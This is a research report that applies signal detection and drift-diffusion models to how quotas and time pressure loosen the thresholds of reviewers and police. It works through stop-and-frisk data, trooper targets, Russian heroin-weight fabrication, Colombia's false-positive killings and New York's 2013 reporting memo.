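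The total starts at a point z between a lower boundary at 0 ("reject") and an upper boundary at a ("accept"). Each new piece of evidence moves it, at an average speed v, called the drift, which is positive for good candidates and negative for bad ones. Random noise is added at every moment, so the total for a good candidate sometimes falls. The reviewer decides as soon as the total reaches a boundary, accepting at a and rejecting at 0.

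When reviewers hurry, the gap between their decision boundaries narrows. They need less evidence for either answer, so they decide sooner, but random noise more often pushes the total evidence across the wrong boundary. False positives and misses both increase. By contrast, *Cortico-subthalamic connection predicts individual differences in value-driven choice bias* models a reward for one answer, or higher odds that it is correct, as a shift in the starting point towards that answer's boundary. When accepting is favoured, the reviewer needs less evidence to accept and more to reject.

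If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 per unit of time, then

probability of accepting = (1 − e^(−2vz)) / (1 − e^(−2va))

The table applies this formula to 1,000 good candidates with a drift of 1 and 1,000 bad ones with a drift of −1. The d' and c columns show what a signal detection analysis would find. The last column gives the average decision time as a share of the unhurried reviewer's.

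| Reviewer | Gap a | Start z | Good accepted | Bad accepted | d' | c | False share | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unhurried, neutral | 2 | 1.0 | 881 | 119 | 2.4 | 0 | 12% | 100% |
| Hurried, neutral | 1 | 0.5 | 731 | 269 | 1.2 | 0 | 27% | 30% |
| Unhurried, leaning to yes | 2 | 1.4 | 957 | 288 | 2.3 | −0.6 | 23% | 88% |
| Hurried, leaning to yes | 1 | 0.9 | 965 | 790 | 1.0 | −1.3 | 45% | 11% |

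Workload pressure alone should produce results like the second row, where skill appears to halve and the threshold doesn't change. An output target with plenty of time should produce results like the third, where the threshold loosens and skill barely changes. The reviewers in these two rows accept similar numbers of bad candidates, but their decision times differ. A reviewer who leans towards yes accepts quickly and rejects slowly, while a neutral reviewer in a hurry does both quickly.

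The fourth row combines the two pressures. The starting point is 0.4 above the middle, as in the third row, but the gap is half as wide, so the same offset covers most of the distance from the middle to "accept". The reviewer accepts 79% of the bad candidates. An analyst who saw only the more negative c might conclude that this reviewer had become much keener to accept, when the only change from the third row is that the reviewer is deciding more hastily. Workload pressure can therefore loosen the measured threshold of anyone who already leans towards accepting, even if no one has asked for more acceptances.

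In practice, haste may affect the two kinds of error less evenly than the second row suggests. The model describes quick choices in which evidence arrives for both answers. But in a search for faults, someone who runs out of time has usually found nothing yet. If "nothing found" means "accept", cutting the search short produces more wrong acceptances without a matching rise in wrong rejections. The reverse is true for a reviewer who has to find a positive reason to accept.

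Caruso and colleagues compared search experiments with no time limit, limits of 8 to 12 seconds and limits under 6 seconds. The limits did not reliably change the effect of rarity on c or d'. Because the comparison tests only whether time limits change people's response to rarity, we can learn little from it about haste itself. Tasks with strict limits may also have had simpler images, which would hide some of the harm from time pressure.

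### Rewards are not quotas

None of these experiments gave people a target number of yes responses. The reward experiment by Zheng and colleagues comes closest, but only correct answers earned points, so people still had a reason to look carefully. If a principal counts acceptances and never checks them, a reviewer scores highest by accepting everything.

People in that experiment were also free to respond weakly to the reward, and they moved only a third of the way. A reviewer who judges the whole poor pool and must accept 250 candidates doesn't have that freedom and has to loosen the cut-off. The laboratory results are therefore a better guide to reviewers who feel encouraged to accept than to those with a fixed number to reach. The dot experiments do suggest that people may set themselves a loose quota by trying to keep their share of yes answers near its usual level.

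### From students and dots to professionals

The low-prevalence effect extends to experts. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe gave radiologists the same breast cancers in two settings. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that the radiologists missed 30% of them in the clinic, where cancer is rare, and 12% in a set of images where it was common. The effect appeared without feedback after each image, probably because the radiologists already knew that cancer is rare among the women they screen. Caruso and colleagues reviewed search experiments and found no reliable difference in how much professionals and novices shifted their thresholds.

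With feedback, both the 25 beginners and the 21 medical professionals in the blood-cell experiment became stricter when the share of blasts fell from 50% to 20%, but the professionals shifted less. Without feedback, neither group shifted significantly. The professionals were also more accurate (80% correct, compared with 68%), and those who had not yet received feedback started with a stricter cut-off, which may reflect their experience of mostly healthy samples. More practice did not obviously reduce the shift, since professionals who examined over 1,000 blood smears a year shifted with feedback, as did those who examined fewer than 500. However, with nine people in each of these groups, only a large difference would have been detectable.

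The same shift can also have different causes. In an earlier experiment, Trueblood and colleagues told people how common blasts were and fitted the drift-diffusion model to their answers. The starting point moved in beginners, but in experts the drift changed more, which suggests that experts' expectations affected how they read each image. If an output target affects experts the same way, they may not feel that they have lowered their standards, because borderline candidates will look better to them.

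Experts and novices don't always shift their thresholds in the same direction. In *Hip fracture or not?*, experts were more willing to report a fracture when fractures were common, while novices were more willing when fractures were rare. The statistical evidence for this difference was fairly weak (p = 0.04), but the finding is a reason not to assume that a result from students will hold for untested specialists.

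Nearly all of these tasks involve looking at something for a few seconds, but a code reviewer or journal referee may spend hours on a single candidate. The ethics board task in the experiment by Levari and colleagues comes closest to such work, but its proposals averaged about 25 words, and the students could only approve or reject them. Real reviewers often ask the researchers a question or send a proposal back for changes in the borderline cases where a shift in threshold matters most.

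## What do police do when they must produce a number?

Unlike the participants in those experiments, many police officers have to produce a set number of yes answers. A supervisor may expect a certain number of stops, tickets or arrests per shift or per month. Each possible stop is a candidate that the officer accepts by stopping someone. Busy streets supply far more candidates than an officer could act on, the officer usually decides alone, and the supervisor sees mainly the count. Someone who must approve a set number of machine-made proposals is in much the same position.

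Unlike that reviewer, an officer also has to find the candidates, so an officer who falls behind can catch up by working harder instead of accepting weaker evidence. Researchers can't calculate d' or c, because nobody finds out what the people officers didn't stop were carrying. They can calculate the yield, which here is the share of stops that turn up what the officer was looking for. Police studies call this the "hit rate", but in signal detection theory that term means the detection rate.

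### New York's stop numbers

New York police recorded about 97,000 street stops in 2002 and 686,000 in 2011, although reported crime fell over that period. In Floyd v. City of New York, a lawsuit over these stops, a federal judge concluded in 2013 that pressure on officers was the most plausible explanation for the increase. The city suggested that officers might just have been recording a larger share of their stops, but offered no evidence for this.

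Much of the pressure came from Compstat, a system of weekly meetings at which police chiefs questioned local commanders about their figures. Commanders passed the pressure down. One Bronx precinct expected its patrol officers to write 20 summonses and make one arrest a month. In Brooklyn's 81st Precinct, an officer secretly recorded a sergeant telling the team how easy it was to fill in the form for a stop. The sergeant said this didn't mean making things up, but "you can always articulate robbery, burglary, whatever the case may be".

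A survey of retired officers is consistent with this. Among those who had left by 1994, 9% reported high pressure to make more stops, compared with 35% of those who left after 2002. The share reporting high pressure to obey legal rules fell from 45% to 36%. Senior officers testified that they discussed the quality of stops, but they mostly meant whether stops took place where and when crimes did. They didn't review whether officers had legal grounds for them.

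Officers failed to name a specific suspected crime in 1% of stops in 2004 and 36% in 2009. We would expect this rise if they were acting on weaker grounds, but careless paperwork could also produce it.

### Stops with almost no chance of success

Goel, Rao and Shroff (2016), in *Precinct or Prejudice?*, estimated how strong the evidence was in individual cases. They chose stops for suspected illegal possession of a weapon, because it is fairly easy to tell whether these succeeded. They fitted a statistical model to about 300,000 such stops from 2009 and 2010 to predict the chance of finding a weapon. The model uses only facts the officer could have known beforehand, such as the place, the time and the reason for suspicion. They then applied it to about 290,000 stops from 2011 and 2012.

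Officers found a weapon, usually a knife, in 3% of the later stops. The estimated chance of finding one was below 1% in 43% of the stops and below 0.5% in 19%.

The predictions closely matched the actual results at every level, so officers found weapons in less than 1% of all the stops with an estimated chance below 1%. In an individual stop, though, the officer may have noticed something that isn't on the form. The records are also flawed because officers fill in the forms after the stop, sometimes with stock justifications, and leave some stops out.

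The chance of finding a weapon varied widely around the 3% average. Goel and colleagues found that the most promising 6% of stops produced half of the weapons, and the most promising 58% produced 90%. These figures imply that about 25% of stops in the top 6% found a weapon, compared with about 0.7% in the bottom 42%. Police could have skipped that bottom 42%, roughly 120,000 stops, and still found 90% of the weapons.

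Under the optimal threshold, stopping someone with a 1% chance of carrying a weapon is worthwhile only if failing to stop an armed person is at least 99 times as bad as stopping an unarmed one. Some people might accept that ratio for guns, but guns were only about a tenth of the weapons found. US law also requires reasonable suspicion for a stop, whatever the ratio. Courts haven't expressed this standard as a percentage, so we can't tell from the estimates how many of the stops were illegal.

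This is good evidence that many officers had very low thresholds, but it doesn't establish that output targets had lowered them. The data don't identify individual officers or their targets, and the study doesn't compare these years with a period of less pressure. Thresholds did appear to vary with place and race. When police stopped black people in public housing, they found a weapon 1% of the time. The model's estimate for the same people on the street in the same precinct is 2%, which suggests that officers required less evidence in public housing. Across the city, officers found weapons on 2.5% of the black people they stopped, compared with an estimated 3.8% if those people had been white and the stops had otherwise been the same.

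### Troopers who just missed their target

Reeves (2024), in *Multitasking, Incentives, and Police Officer Behavior*, linked targets to individual officers. Troopers in the Washington State Patrol, which polices the state's highways, generally have a target of eight to ten violations per shift, averaged over the month. One traffic stop can produce several violations. Troopers who fall short may face a talk with their sergeant or a performance improvement plan. Reeves combined the targets with activity records from 2010 to September 2018.

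When troopers moved to a place with a different target, their output changed almost at once. Each additional violation in the target led troopers to record about 0.52 more per shift. Their output had shown no trend before the move, so the Patrol probably wasn't selecting troopers whose output was already changing. But the Patrol sets targets partly by traffic volume, so some of the increase may reflect more offences in busier places.

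Reeves therefore also compared troopers who stayed in the same place. A trooper who finishes the month just below the target is probably much like one who finishes just above it, because bad weather or a quiet road can account for the difference. If they behave differently the next month, the missed target is the likely cause. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity design. Troopers who had just missed the target were 3.2 percentage points more likely to meet it the following month than those who had just met it. The gap was 4.8 points among troopers close to missing the target for a second month in a row. Reeves found no such gap when repeating the test with made-up targets above and below the real one.

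Much of the extra output was non-moving violations, such as those involving licences, equipment and paperwork. Troopers recorded more violations per stop, but the evidence that they made more stops was less clear. They also returned to enforcement sooner after attending a crash.

The comparison around the target supports only a narrow causal claim about how troopers near the target respond to just missing it. It doesn't show what would happen if a force introduced a target or doubled an existing one. The transfer result is weaker causal evidence because of the differences in traffic. Reeves also found that troopers who had missed the target were 1.4 percentage points more likely to take over a week after a crash to file the report, but that figure compares group averages, not just troopers right at the target.

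Officers in New York may catch up in a similar way. Auerbach (2017), in *Does the New York City Police Department Rely on Quotas?*, analysed traffic tickets from 2014 and 2015 in the 81st Precinct, where the officer had recorded the sergeant. State law prohibited ticket quotas, but supervisors still assessed each officer's productivity on the 7th, 14th and 21st and at the end of each month. Officers wrote 6% more tickets per day in the second half of the month. Crashes stayed flat, which suggests that drivers weren't behaving any worse.

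Officers five tickets behind the precinct's median in one review period wrote tickets at a rate 10% above average in the next, while those five ahead wrote them at a rate 30% below average. This is weaker evidence than the Washington comparison. An officer who has an unusually quiet week will tend to write more tickets the next week anyway, and Auerbach notes that rotating schedules could also explain the pattern. The differences between parts of the month were no longer statistically significant after adjustment for things like weekdays and holidays.

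### Weaker evidence or easier offences?

Officers can produce more without accepting weaker evidence. A trooper who needs two more violations before the end of a shift could patrol for longer and catch two more speeding drivers, or could write up an expired registration and a broken light on a car already at the roadside. The violations are real in both cases. The trooper would be loosening the evidence threshold by ticketing drivers who may or may not have been holding a phone. The trooper could also invent the violations.

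| Response to a target | What the officer does | Possible sign in the records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More work | Finds more cases and applies the usual standard | Extra cases hold up as often as the usual ones |
| Easier offences | Turns to minor offences that are quick to find and prove | The mix of offences changes |
| Loosening | Acts on weaker evidence | Extra cases of the same kind hold up less often |
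| Fabrication | Alters or invents the evidence | Cases cluster just above a legal limit, or conflict with independent records |

Less skill or a worse pool can also make extra cases hold up less often, so the sign for loosening isn't proof of it.

Most of the extra violations in Washington seem to come from officers switching to easier offences. Officers can usually be sure that a registration has expired, but the Patrol cares more about speeding and drunk driving, which have more to do with crashes. A code reviewer with a target for merged changes could similarly meet it by approving many spelling corrections. Few of the approvals would be mistaken, but the extra ones would be worth little.

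Whether a change counts as loosening can also depend on what the principal wants. Suppose a trooper begins stopping drivers who are 5 mph over the limit instead of only those who are 10 over. The extra stops are all correct if the principal wants to catch everyone who speeds, but they rest on weaker evidence if the aim is to find dangerous drivers. Reeves couldn't check whether troopers lowered their threshold this way, because the data didn't include speeds.

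Vehicle searches come closer to a test of loosening, since a search either finds something illegal or doesn't. Troopers who had just missed their target searched slightly more vehicles, and the share of searches that found something fell slightly, but both estimates are imprecise. A small fall in the average can hide much worse results among the additional searches. Suppose troopers go from 100 searches with a 30% success rate to 110 searches with a 29% success rate. Successful searches rise from 30 to about 32, so only about two of the ten additional searches succeed.

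In counties where troopers concentrated more on enforcement, courts dismissed a larger share of traffic cases and more often found that the driver had not committed the offence. This is another hint that troopers loosened their standards, but Reeves could compare only county averages, not the outcomes of individual tickets, and the counties may differ in other ways, such as how strict their judges are. Courts also don't examine a ticket if the driver pays it. Drivers seemed to contest fewer tickets in poorer counties, so dismissals may undercount mistakes there.

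### When officers change the evidence

Signal detection theory describes someone who judges evidence without altering it. In Russia, possession of heroin becomes a more serious crime at 2.5 grams, and the law counts the weight of any sugar or flour mixed in with the drug. *Under Pressure?* (Travova, 2023) examined heroin cases from 2013 and 2014 and found unusually few just below 2.5 grams and a large cluster just above. The excess was about six times the number of cases that would normally fall in that range.

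Adding powder to the drugs would produce a gap below the limit and a cluster above it, whereas a lower standard of proof would not. A former police officer described this practice in an interview. A laboratory weighs the drugs again later, and its weights matched those of the police in 93% of heroin cases. But this second weighing wouldn't reveal the added powder, because the mixture really is heavier.

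The size of the cluster fits the officers' incentives. The regular police compared each station with its own results from the previous year, so officers knew what number they had to reach. A separate drug agency ranked its regional offices against one another, so its officers could only guess what number they needed. The excess above the limit was 8.3 times the expected number of cases for the regular police and 3.3 times for the drug agency. Among the regular police, the excess was larger at stations that hadn't yet matched the previous year's number of serious cases, although the difference was only marginally significant.

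Travova estimates that police pushed about 4% of all heroin offenders over a punishment limit. Among drug users, this added about one year to sentences that would otherwise have averaged 1.5 years. The evidence is indirect, and some officers may have added powder to extract bribes. Cocaine is also sold as a white powder, but there was no similar cluster at its limit. Travova suggests that cocaine users were harder targets because the drug was expensive and associated with the elite.

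Travova also found that drug cases rose by about 4% in the 30 days up to the day a station matched its previous year's total, then fell back. Some of this rise may be automatic, because a station can only reach that total on a day when it registers a crime.

The most extreme example comes from Colombia. *The Perils of High-Powered Incentives* (Acemoglu, Fergusson and colleagues, 2020) covers 2003 to 2008, when soldiers could earn money, holidays and promotions for killing left-wing guerrillas. Soldiers killed civilians, placed weapons on their bodies and reported them as guerrillas killed in combat. The UN's human rights office says there may have been as many as 5,000 victims. A colonel who confessed to 57 of these killings said the army forced out or transferred people who didn't meet a quota of kills.

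Colombians call these deaths "false positives", but the soldiers had not mistaken civilians for guerrillas. They could have told the two apart perfectly and still done the same thing. Acemoglu and colleagues separate accidental from deliberate killings with a simple model:

q_F = χ × q_T + a_F + random variation

Here q_T is the logarithm of the number of guerrillas killed, and q_F is the logarithm of the number of civilians killed and reported as guerrillas. The term χ × q_T represents accidental deaths, which increase with real fighting, and a_F is the effort soldiers put into deliberate killing. These civilian deaths rose sharply during the reward period while guerrilla deaths fell. If most of them had been accidents, the two should have risen and fallen together.

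The physical evidence points to staging rather than loosening. Some of the dead had their boots on the wrong feet, and forensic tests showed that a weapon found with one body had not been fired. Loosening could also make the two numbers diverge, because soldiers who fire on weaker evidence kill more civilians for each guerrilla, which raises χ.

The killings increased more in areas where colonels commanded a larger share of the brigades and where local courts were weaker. Colonels had more to gain than generals, because promotion to general is the hardest step in a Colombian officer's career. Acemoglu and colleagues say these comparisons don't establish cause, since other conditions may have changed at the same time. The killings declined after the press exposed them in 2008, but the government then withdrew the rewards and dismissed senior officers, so it's hard to tell which change mattered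 most.

Fabrication can also hide looser standards from anyone who relies on the yield. If an officer makes 100 stops, finds weapons in 30 of them and plants weapons in another 20, the recorded yield is 50% but the true yield is 30%. Whoever set the target can't conclude from a steady or rising yield that standards have held unless someone has independently checked the evidence.

### The case for targets

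Troopers in Washington work with little supervision, and a sergeant can't easily tell whether a trooper with few violations had a quiet road or made little effort. Patrol leaders told state legislators that they needed a numerical measure to give troopers feedback. Rewarding troopers for preventing crashes would be better, but the number of crashes depends too much on luck. Reeves cites several studies in which more traffic enforcement was associated with fewer crashes, so a target for violations may still serve the Patrol's real aim.

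An officer without a target may also have the wrong threshold. An officer who never stops a car makes no wrong stops but misses every dangerous driver. If officers make too few stops because each one takes effort, a target could move them closer to the best threshold.

The yield can also understate the benefits of a stop. If people leave their weapons at home because they expect the police to stop them, stops that find nothing may still prevent violence. Supporters of New York's policy argued that it reduced serious crime in this way, and crime did fall substantially after the police adopted it in the early 1990s. Goel and colleagues consider the claim difficult to assess.

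Reeves estimated one part of the trade-off in Washington. Slow crash reports delay insurance payments to victims, but the time troopers gain for enforcement may prevent other crashes. Under most assumptions Reeves tried, the costs roughly equaled or slightly exceeded the benefits, even without counting the harm that fines do to poor drivers. In simulations, raising or lowering all the targets improved some outcomes but not others. Assigning troopers to places that suited their strengths worked better, because troopers differed widely in how they balanced enforcement against other duties.

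In a passage that Auerbach quotes, the judge in the New York case wrote that numerical goals for stops might be appropriate once the police had an effective system to ensure that the stops were constitutional.

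## When police make fewer stops, are the remaining ones better?

If pressure to make more stops leads officers to act on weaker evidence, easing the pressure should produce fewer stops and a higher yield. Researchers could test this because the number of stops has fallen sharply several times for reasons that had little to do with crime. They found that the yield rose in some places as stops fell but hardly changed in others.

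### The most suspicious people first

Economists usually assume that officers weigh the cost of a search against the chance that it will find something. In a simple model by Abrams, Fang and Goonetilleke (2023), in *Do Cops Know Who to Stop?*, an officer frisks someone if

q > C + λ

q is the officer's estimate of the chance that the person is carrying contraband (illegal items such as drugs, weapons or stolen goods). C is the effort of the frisk, and λ is the value of what the officer could otherwise do with the time, both as fractions of the value of finding contraband. If C is 0.02 and λ is 0.03, the officer frisks anyone with more than a 5% chance of carrying contraband. If time becomes scarcer and λ rises to 0.08, the threshold becomes 10%. The officer then no longer frisks people between 5% and 10%, and the yield goes up.

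We can add an output target to this model by subtracting from the threshold the credit an officer gets for any frisk, whatever it finds. A credit of 0.04 would lower the threshold from 5% to 1%, and a credit above 0.05 would give the officer a reason to frisk everybody.

In the model, officers frisk the most suspicious people first, so each additional frisk is less likely to succeed. If officers choose people at random, the success rate is the same however many they frisk.

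Officers with good judgement can also make fewer stops without raising the yield, by spending less time looking. The table below illustrates this with Goel and colleagues' estimates for weapon stops in New York.

| What officers do | Stops | Weapons found | Yield |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continue as before | 1,000 | 30 | 3.0% |
| Look 42% less, with the same threshold | 580 | 17 | 3.0% |
| Look as much, but skip the least promising 42% | 580 | 27 | 4.7% |
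| Look as much, but make only the most promising 6% | 60 | 15 | 25% |

When officers spend less time looking for people to stop, their stops of armed and unarmed people fall in proportion, so the share of stops that find a weapon stays the same. That share rises only if officers require stronger suspicion before they stop someone.

### The average stop and the last one

To find out how low a threshold is, researchers would need the yield of the weakest stops officers still make. Records usually give only the average yield, which also includes stops with evidence well above the threshold. Economists call this the inframarginality problem.

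Suppose two officers each make 100 searches and find contraband in 30, a yield of 30%. The first searches only people with a 30% chance of carrying it. The second searches 50 people with a 55% chance and 50 with a 5% chance. If both make 50 fewer searches, and the second officer drops the people with a 5% chance, the first officer loses half of the finds and the yield stays at 30%. The second loses about 8% of the finds, and the yield rises to 55%.

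A sudden fall in stops can reveal the yield of the stops that officers dropped. In the table, officers who skip the 420 least promising stops miss 3 weapons, so the dropped stops had a yield of 0.7%. This calculation works only if nothing else changes. In an influential model by Knowles, Persico and Todd, which Abrams and colleagues discuss, people respond to the risk of a search. If police search less, more people carry contraband, which raises the base rate and therefore the yield. The yield would also rise if more people armed themselves for some other reason.

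### The sudden falls of 2020

Police in Chicago and Philadelphia cut back sharply on stops twice in 2020, first when the pandemic began and again after the protests over a Minneapolis officer's killing of George Floyd. The second drop is the better test, because the pandemic also kept people off the streets. After the protests began, pedestrian frisks fell by 39% in Chicago and 74% in Philadelphia. Abrams and colleagues compared the change in the share of these frisks that found a gun with the change over the same weeks in earlier years. That share rose by 2.6 percentage points in Chicago, where the average was 2.7%, and by 1.3 points in Philadelphia, where it was about 1.8%.

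They made eight such estimates, covering both cities, pedestrians and vehicles, and guns and all contraband. Seven were positive, but only three were statistically significant.

Philadelphia's gun yield rose only a little for such a large cut in frisks. If the yield started at its 1.8% average and rose to 3.1%, police found less than half as many guns as before, and the frisks they dropped would have found a gun about 1.3% of the time, not far below the average. Abrams and colleagues describe the city's pattern as "almost consistent with random policing".

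Another explanation is that many officers made no stops at all. The number of officer pairs making stops in Philadelphia fell by about 75%, while the stops per pair fell by about 35%. Only the second change suggests that individual officers became choosier. When the pandemic began, stops per pair in Philadelphia didn't fall, and three of the four estimates of the change in search yields there were slightly negative. Among officers who kept making stops after the protests, yields generally rose by about as much as in the main results.

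The estimated rise of 2.6 points in Chicago's gun yield looks too large to be explained by officers dropping fruitless frisks. If the yield started at 2.7% and officers dropped 39% of their frisks, all of them fruitless, it would have risen by only 1.7 points. The estimate may be too high by chance, or more people may have been carrying guns. Shootings in Chicago rose by over 45% after the protests. In eight police districts where shootings rose by only 6%, the gun yield still went up by 4 points, but that estimate was too imprecise to be statistically significant.

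### Sixteen cities, guns and drugs

*Stop and Frisk Around the Country* (Abrams and Goonetilleke, 2025) covers over 8 million stops in 16 US cities from 2019 to 2023. Pedestrian frisks fell by around 45% on average. The share of frisks that found a gun rose in almost every city with suitable data, but the share that found contraband of any kind, mostly drugs, hardly changed in many of them.

As searches fell, the overall yield rose in six cities for vehicles but in only two for pedestrians. The law may explain the difference. Officers may frisk someone only if they reasonably suspect that the person is armed and dangerous, so any drugs they find are a by-product. If officers require stronger signs of a gun before frisking, there is no reason to expect them to find drugs more often. To search a vehicle, however, officers need probable cause to expect evidence of a crime, which can include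 drugs.

Abrams and Goonetilleke warn that these are correlations over four years in which much else changed. Gun ownership rose substantially during the pandemic, so part of the higher gun yield probably reflects a higher base rate. The contrast with drugs still suggests that a stricter threshold improves only the quality people are judging. If code reviewers approve fewer changes because they insist on cleaner tests, the share of approved changes with security holes may stay the same.

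### Arrests that keep an officer at work

A Dallas patrol officer typically spends several hours processing an arrest. Near the end of a shift, this often means overtime at 150% of normal pay. Critics have long suspected officers of making weak arrests late in their shifts for the money, a practice nicknamed "collars for dollars".

Chalfin and Goncalves (2022), in *Professional Motivations in the Public Sector*, found the opposite in records from January 2015 to March 2019. Because shifts overlap, they could compare officers working in the same area at the same hour but at different points in their shifts. Arrests were 28% less frequent in the final hour than in the middle of the shift, and the chance that an arrest led to a conviction rose by about 9 percentage points over the shift. They conclude that officers want to go home, so they require stronger evidence when an arrest would keep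 them at work.

These two figures have different starting points, however. Officers made an arrest in about 1.3% of first hours and 2.1% of fourth hours, which implies about 1.5% of final hours. The 9-point figure compares the end of the shift with the first hour, when arrests were about as rare. A rising threshold can't by itself explain why arrests and convictions both rose early in the shift. It fits the later hours better, when arrests fell and convictions continued to rise.

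Other explanations for the change in later hours fit the evidence fairly poorly. Arrests per emergency call also fell by about 22%, so fewer calls don't fully explain the drop in arrests. Officers who had already worked another job that day should have been more tired, but they cut their late arrests by at most 7% more than usual. The improvement in convictions came almost entirely from minor offences, where officers have the most freedom to let someone go.

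### Texas troopers who search more

Texas state troopers who searched more drivers found contraband in about the same share of their searches, which doesn't fit the simple model. Feigenberg and Miller (2021), in *Would Eliminating Racial Disparities in Motor Vehicle Searches Have Efficiency Costs?*, examined about 5 million speeding stops from 2009 to 2015. Troopers searched about 1% of the drivers they stopped, and 31% of the searches found contraband. Some troopers searched almost nobody, while those at the 90th percentile searched about 3% of drivers. Every 100 additional searches produced about 33 finds, so troopers who searched twice as often found contraband about twice as often. If the troopers who searched more had looser thresholds, their additional searches should have succeeded less often.

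Feigenberg and Miller suggest that troopers can recognise which drivers are suspicious but can't rank those drivers by how likely they are to carry contraband. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 stopped drivers look suspicious, and a third of those 50 carry contraband. A trooper who searches 15 of them finds contraband on about 5, and one who searches 30 finds it on about 10. The share of searches that find contraband falls only when a trooper has searched all 50 and moves on to drivers who look less suspicious.

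The report's earlier examples assume two bell curves of equal width. A stronger impression then always means a higher chance that the candidate is good, so a reviewer can always raise the yield by raising the cut-off. In the Texas model, that chance stops rising once the impression reaches a certain strength, and raising the cut-off beyond that point loses finds without improving the yield.

Differences in skill could also hide diminishing returns if the troopers who search the most are also the best at spotting contraband, since their skill could offset their looser thresholds. Abrams and colleagues raise this objection to comparisons between officers. Feigenberg and Miller addressed it by studying troopers who worked in more than one area, where usual search rates differed. When the same trooper searched more, the additional searches were about as productive as the comparison between troopers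 had suggested. This makes skill a less likely explanation, but the result covers only troopers who searched very few drivers.

Results from elsewhere are mixed. Abrams and colleagues summarise a 2021 study in which Gelbach found that Florida officers who searched more had lower yields, as the model predicts. In Harris County, Texas, officers who searched more had higher yields among white and Hispanic drivers. Diminishing returns can't produce the Texas pattern, but greater skill among the most active officers could.

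Troopers also seem to accept weaker evidence when acting on it is less trouble for them. Feigenberg and Miller (2025), in *Class Disparities and Discrimination in Traffic Stops and Searches*, compared stops of the same drivers in different vehicles and found that troopers were more likely to search them in a low-status vehicle. These additional searches were less likely to find contraband when the driver had a low income. Feigenberg and Miller argue that this is partly because arresting low-income drivers is less hassle for troopers.

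### The New York memo of 5 March 2013

New York offers an unusually clear test because a new rule took effect there on a known day. Officers filled in a form after each stop, mostly by ticking boxes. They were also supposed to write the details in their notebooks, but supervisors didn't routinely collect these notes. On 4 March 2013, the lawyers suing the city over its stops asked the court to require a written explanation on the form. The next day, Chief of Patrol James Hall sent all patrol commanders a memo requiring officers, from then on, to photocopy their notes explaining each stop and hand them to a supervisor after every shift.

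*Modern Police Tactics, Police-Citizen Interactions, and the Prospects for Reform* (Mummolo, 2018) analysed about 830,000 stops for suspected weapon possession from 2008 to 2015. For years before the memo, the share of these stops that found a weapon was stable at about 3.5%. On the day of the memo, it jumped by 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on how the statistical model handled trends over time. Crime and the police workforce are unlikely to have changed abruptly that same day, so the memo is the most plausible cause.

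The share of weapon stops that found a weapon rose because officers made far fewer stops, while the number that found a weapon didn't change detectably. The largest estimated drop was 120 weapon stops a day, though some models gave much lower estimates.

With a higher threshold, police should find fewer weapons, but the drop may be too small to notice. In 2011 and 2012, police found about 12 weapons a day in such stops. Goel and colleagues estimated that skipping the 42% of stops least likely to turn up a weapon would have missed only about one a day, a drop too small for Mummolo's models to detect reliably. The number of weapons found fell to low levels in later years, but by then the city had lost the court case and had a new mayor and police commissioner, so we can't tell how much of that fall the memo caused.

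Mummolo also interviewed six officers. Several thought that supervisors would now look for reasons to punish them. "They're really watching us now," one recalled thinking. Some said the memo led colleagues to avoid stops unless they saw something highly incriminating. Finding an illegal gun still brought prestige, so officers still had a strong reason to make the most promising stops. Six volunteers can't represent a force of over 30,000, but their account fits the data.

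Officers could also have raised the recorded yield by changing the paperwork. If they had labelled fruitless weapon stops as something else, stops in other categories should have become more common, but those fell too. If they had left failed stops unrecorded, the yield should have risen less among uniformed officers, who ran a greater risk because people could identify them in a complaint, but it rose by nearly the same amount.

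Stops had already fallen sharply in 2012, possibly because supervisors were demanding fewer of them as public criticism grew, but the yield stayed about the same. If officers had been making weak stops only to reach a number, we would expect those stops to disappear first when the demand eased, and the yield to rise. Mummolo concludes that ending the alleged quotas without the reporting rule wouldn't have raised the yield. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the memo's effect, because the fall in 2012 was gradual and its cause is uncertain.

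### Banning quotas

At least 22 US states have laws against police quotas. Edwards and Rushin (2024), in *The Effect of Police Quota Laws*, studied highway patrols in four states that restricted quotas between 2010 and 2015, and in six states without such laws. They also analysed about 4 million pedestrian stops in New York City from 2004 to 2022.

There was little evidence that the bans reduced stops or citations. In the highway patrols, citations per month and citations per stop rose slightly. Some evidence suggests that vehicle searches found contraband more often after the bans. This can happen without fewer stops, because a trooper can stop as many drivers as before and be more selective about whom to search.

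New York's experience suggests why the numbers didn't fall. In 2010, after a newspaper published the secret recordings from the 81st Precinct, the state banned quotas for stops. Hall, who later wrote the 2013 memo, told supervisors that the law prohibited only specific numerical targets and penalties for missing them. The department continued to evaluate officers on their numbers of summonses, stops and arrests, which it called "performance goals".

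Edwards and Rushin offer two other possible reasons. Some departments replaced quotas with systems that let officers see one another's numbers, and the competition may have created as much pressure as a quota. The laws are also hard to enforce, and few cases reach court. If the pressure continued despite the bans, we can't use them to learn what would happen without it.

### Looking less or choosing better

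Much of the disagreement makes sense if we separate looking less often for people to stop from requiring stronger grounds for each stop. In Philadelphia, most of the drop in stops came from officers who made none. New York's officers in 2012 may likewise have quit looking after a smaller number of stops, without changing their thresholds. The Dallas study counted arrests per emergency call, so officers handling fewer calls can't explain its result. New York's memo discouraged weak stops in particular, because an officer would struggle to justify them in writing.

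Looking less can't explain the Texas result, because Feigenberg and Miller measured searches as a share of drivers troopers had already stopped. The likely limit in Texas is the troopers' ability to tell suspicious drivers apart. New York's officers seem to have had more information than they used. Goel and colleagues could identify the least promising stops from facts officers had beforehand, and after the memo, officers dropped mostly fruitless stops. This suggests that their earlier thresholds were loose, not just that they were bad at spotting weapons. But having to write an explanation may also have made officers look more carefully, and we can't separate better judgement from a higher threshold using the records.

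The same distinction applies to reviewers of machine-made candidates. In the earlier example, a reviewer with a poor pool of 1,000 candidates had to loosen the cut-off to reach a target of 250, and 70% of the acceptances were false. Suppose the principal lowers the target to 155. If the reviewer returns to the old cut-off and reads all 1,000 candidates, the false share falls to 61%. If the reviewer keeps the loose cut-off and stops after 620, the false share stays at 70%. A principal who counts only acceptances could not tell the two cases apart, because both produce 155.

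## What do expert reviewers do when they have less time per case?

Patent examination is a good test of workload pressure because the US Patent Office sets how many hours each application should take but doesn't ask examiners to grant more patents. Applications also keep arriving, so examiners don't have to find their own cases, unlike police officers with an output target, who have to go out and find people to stop.

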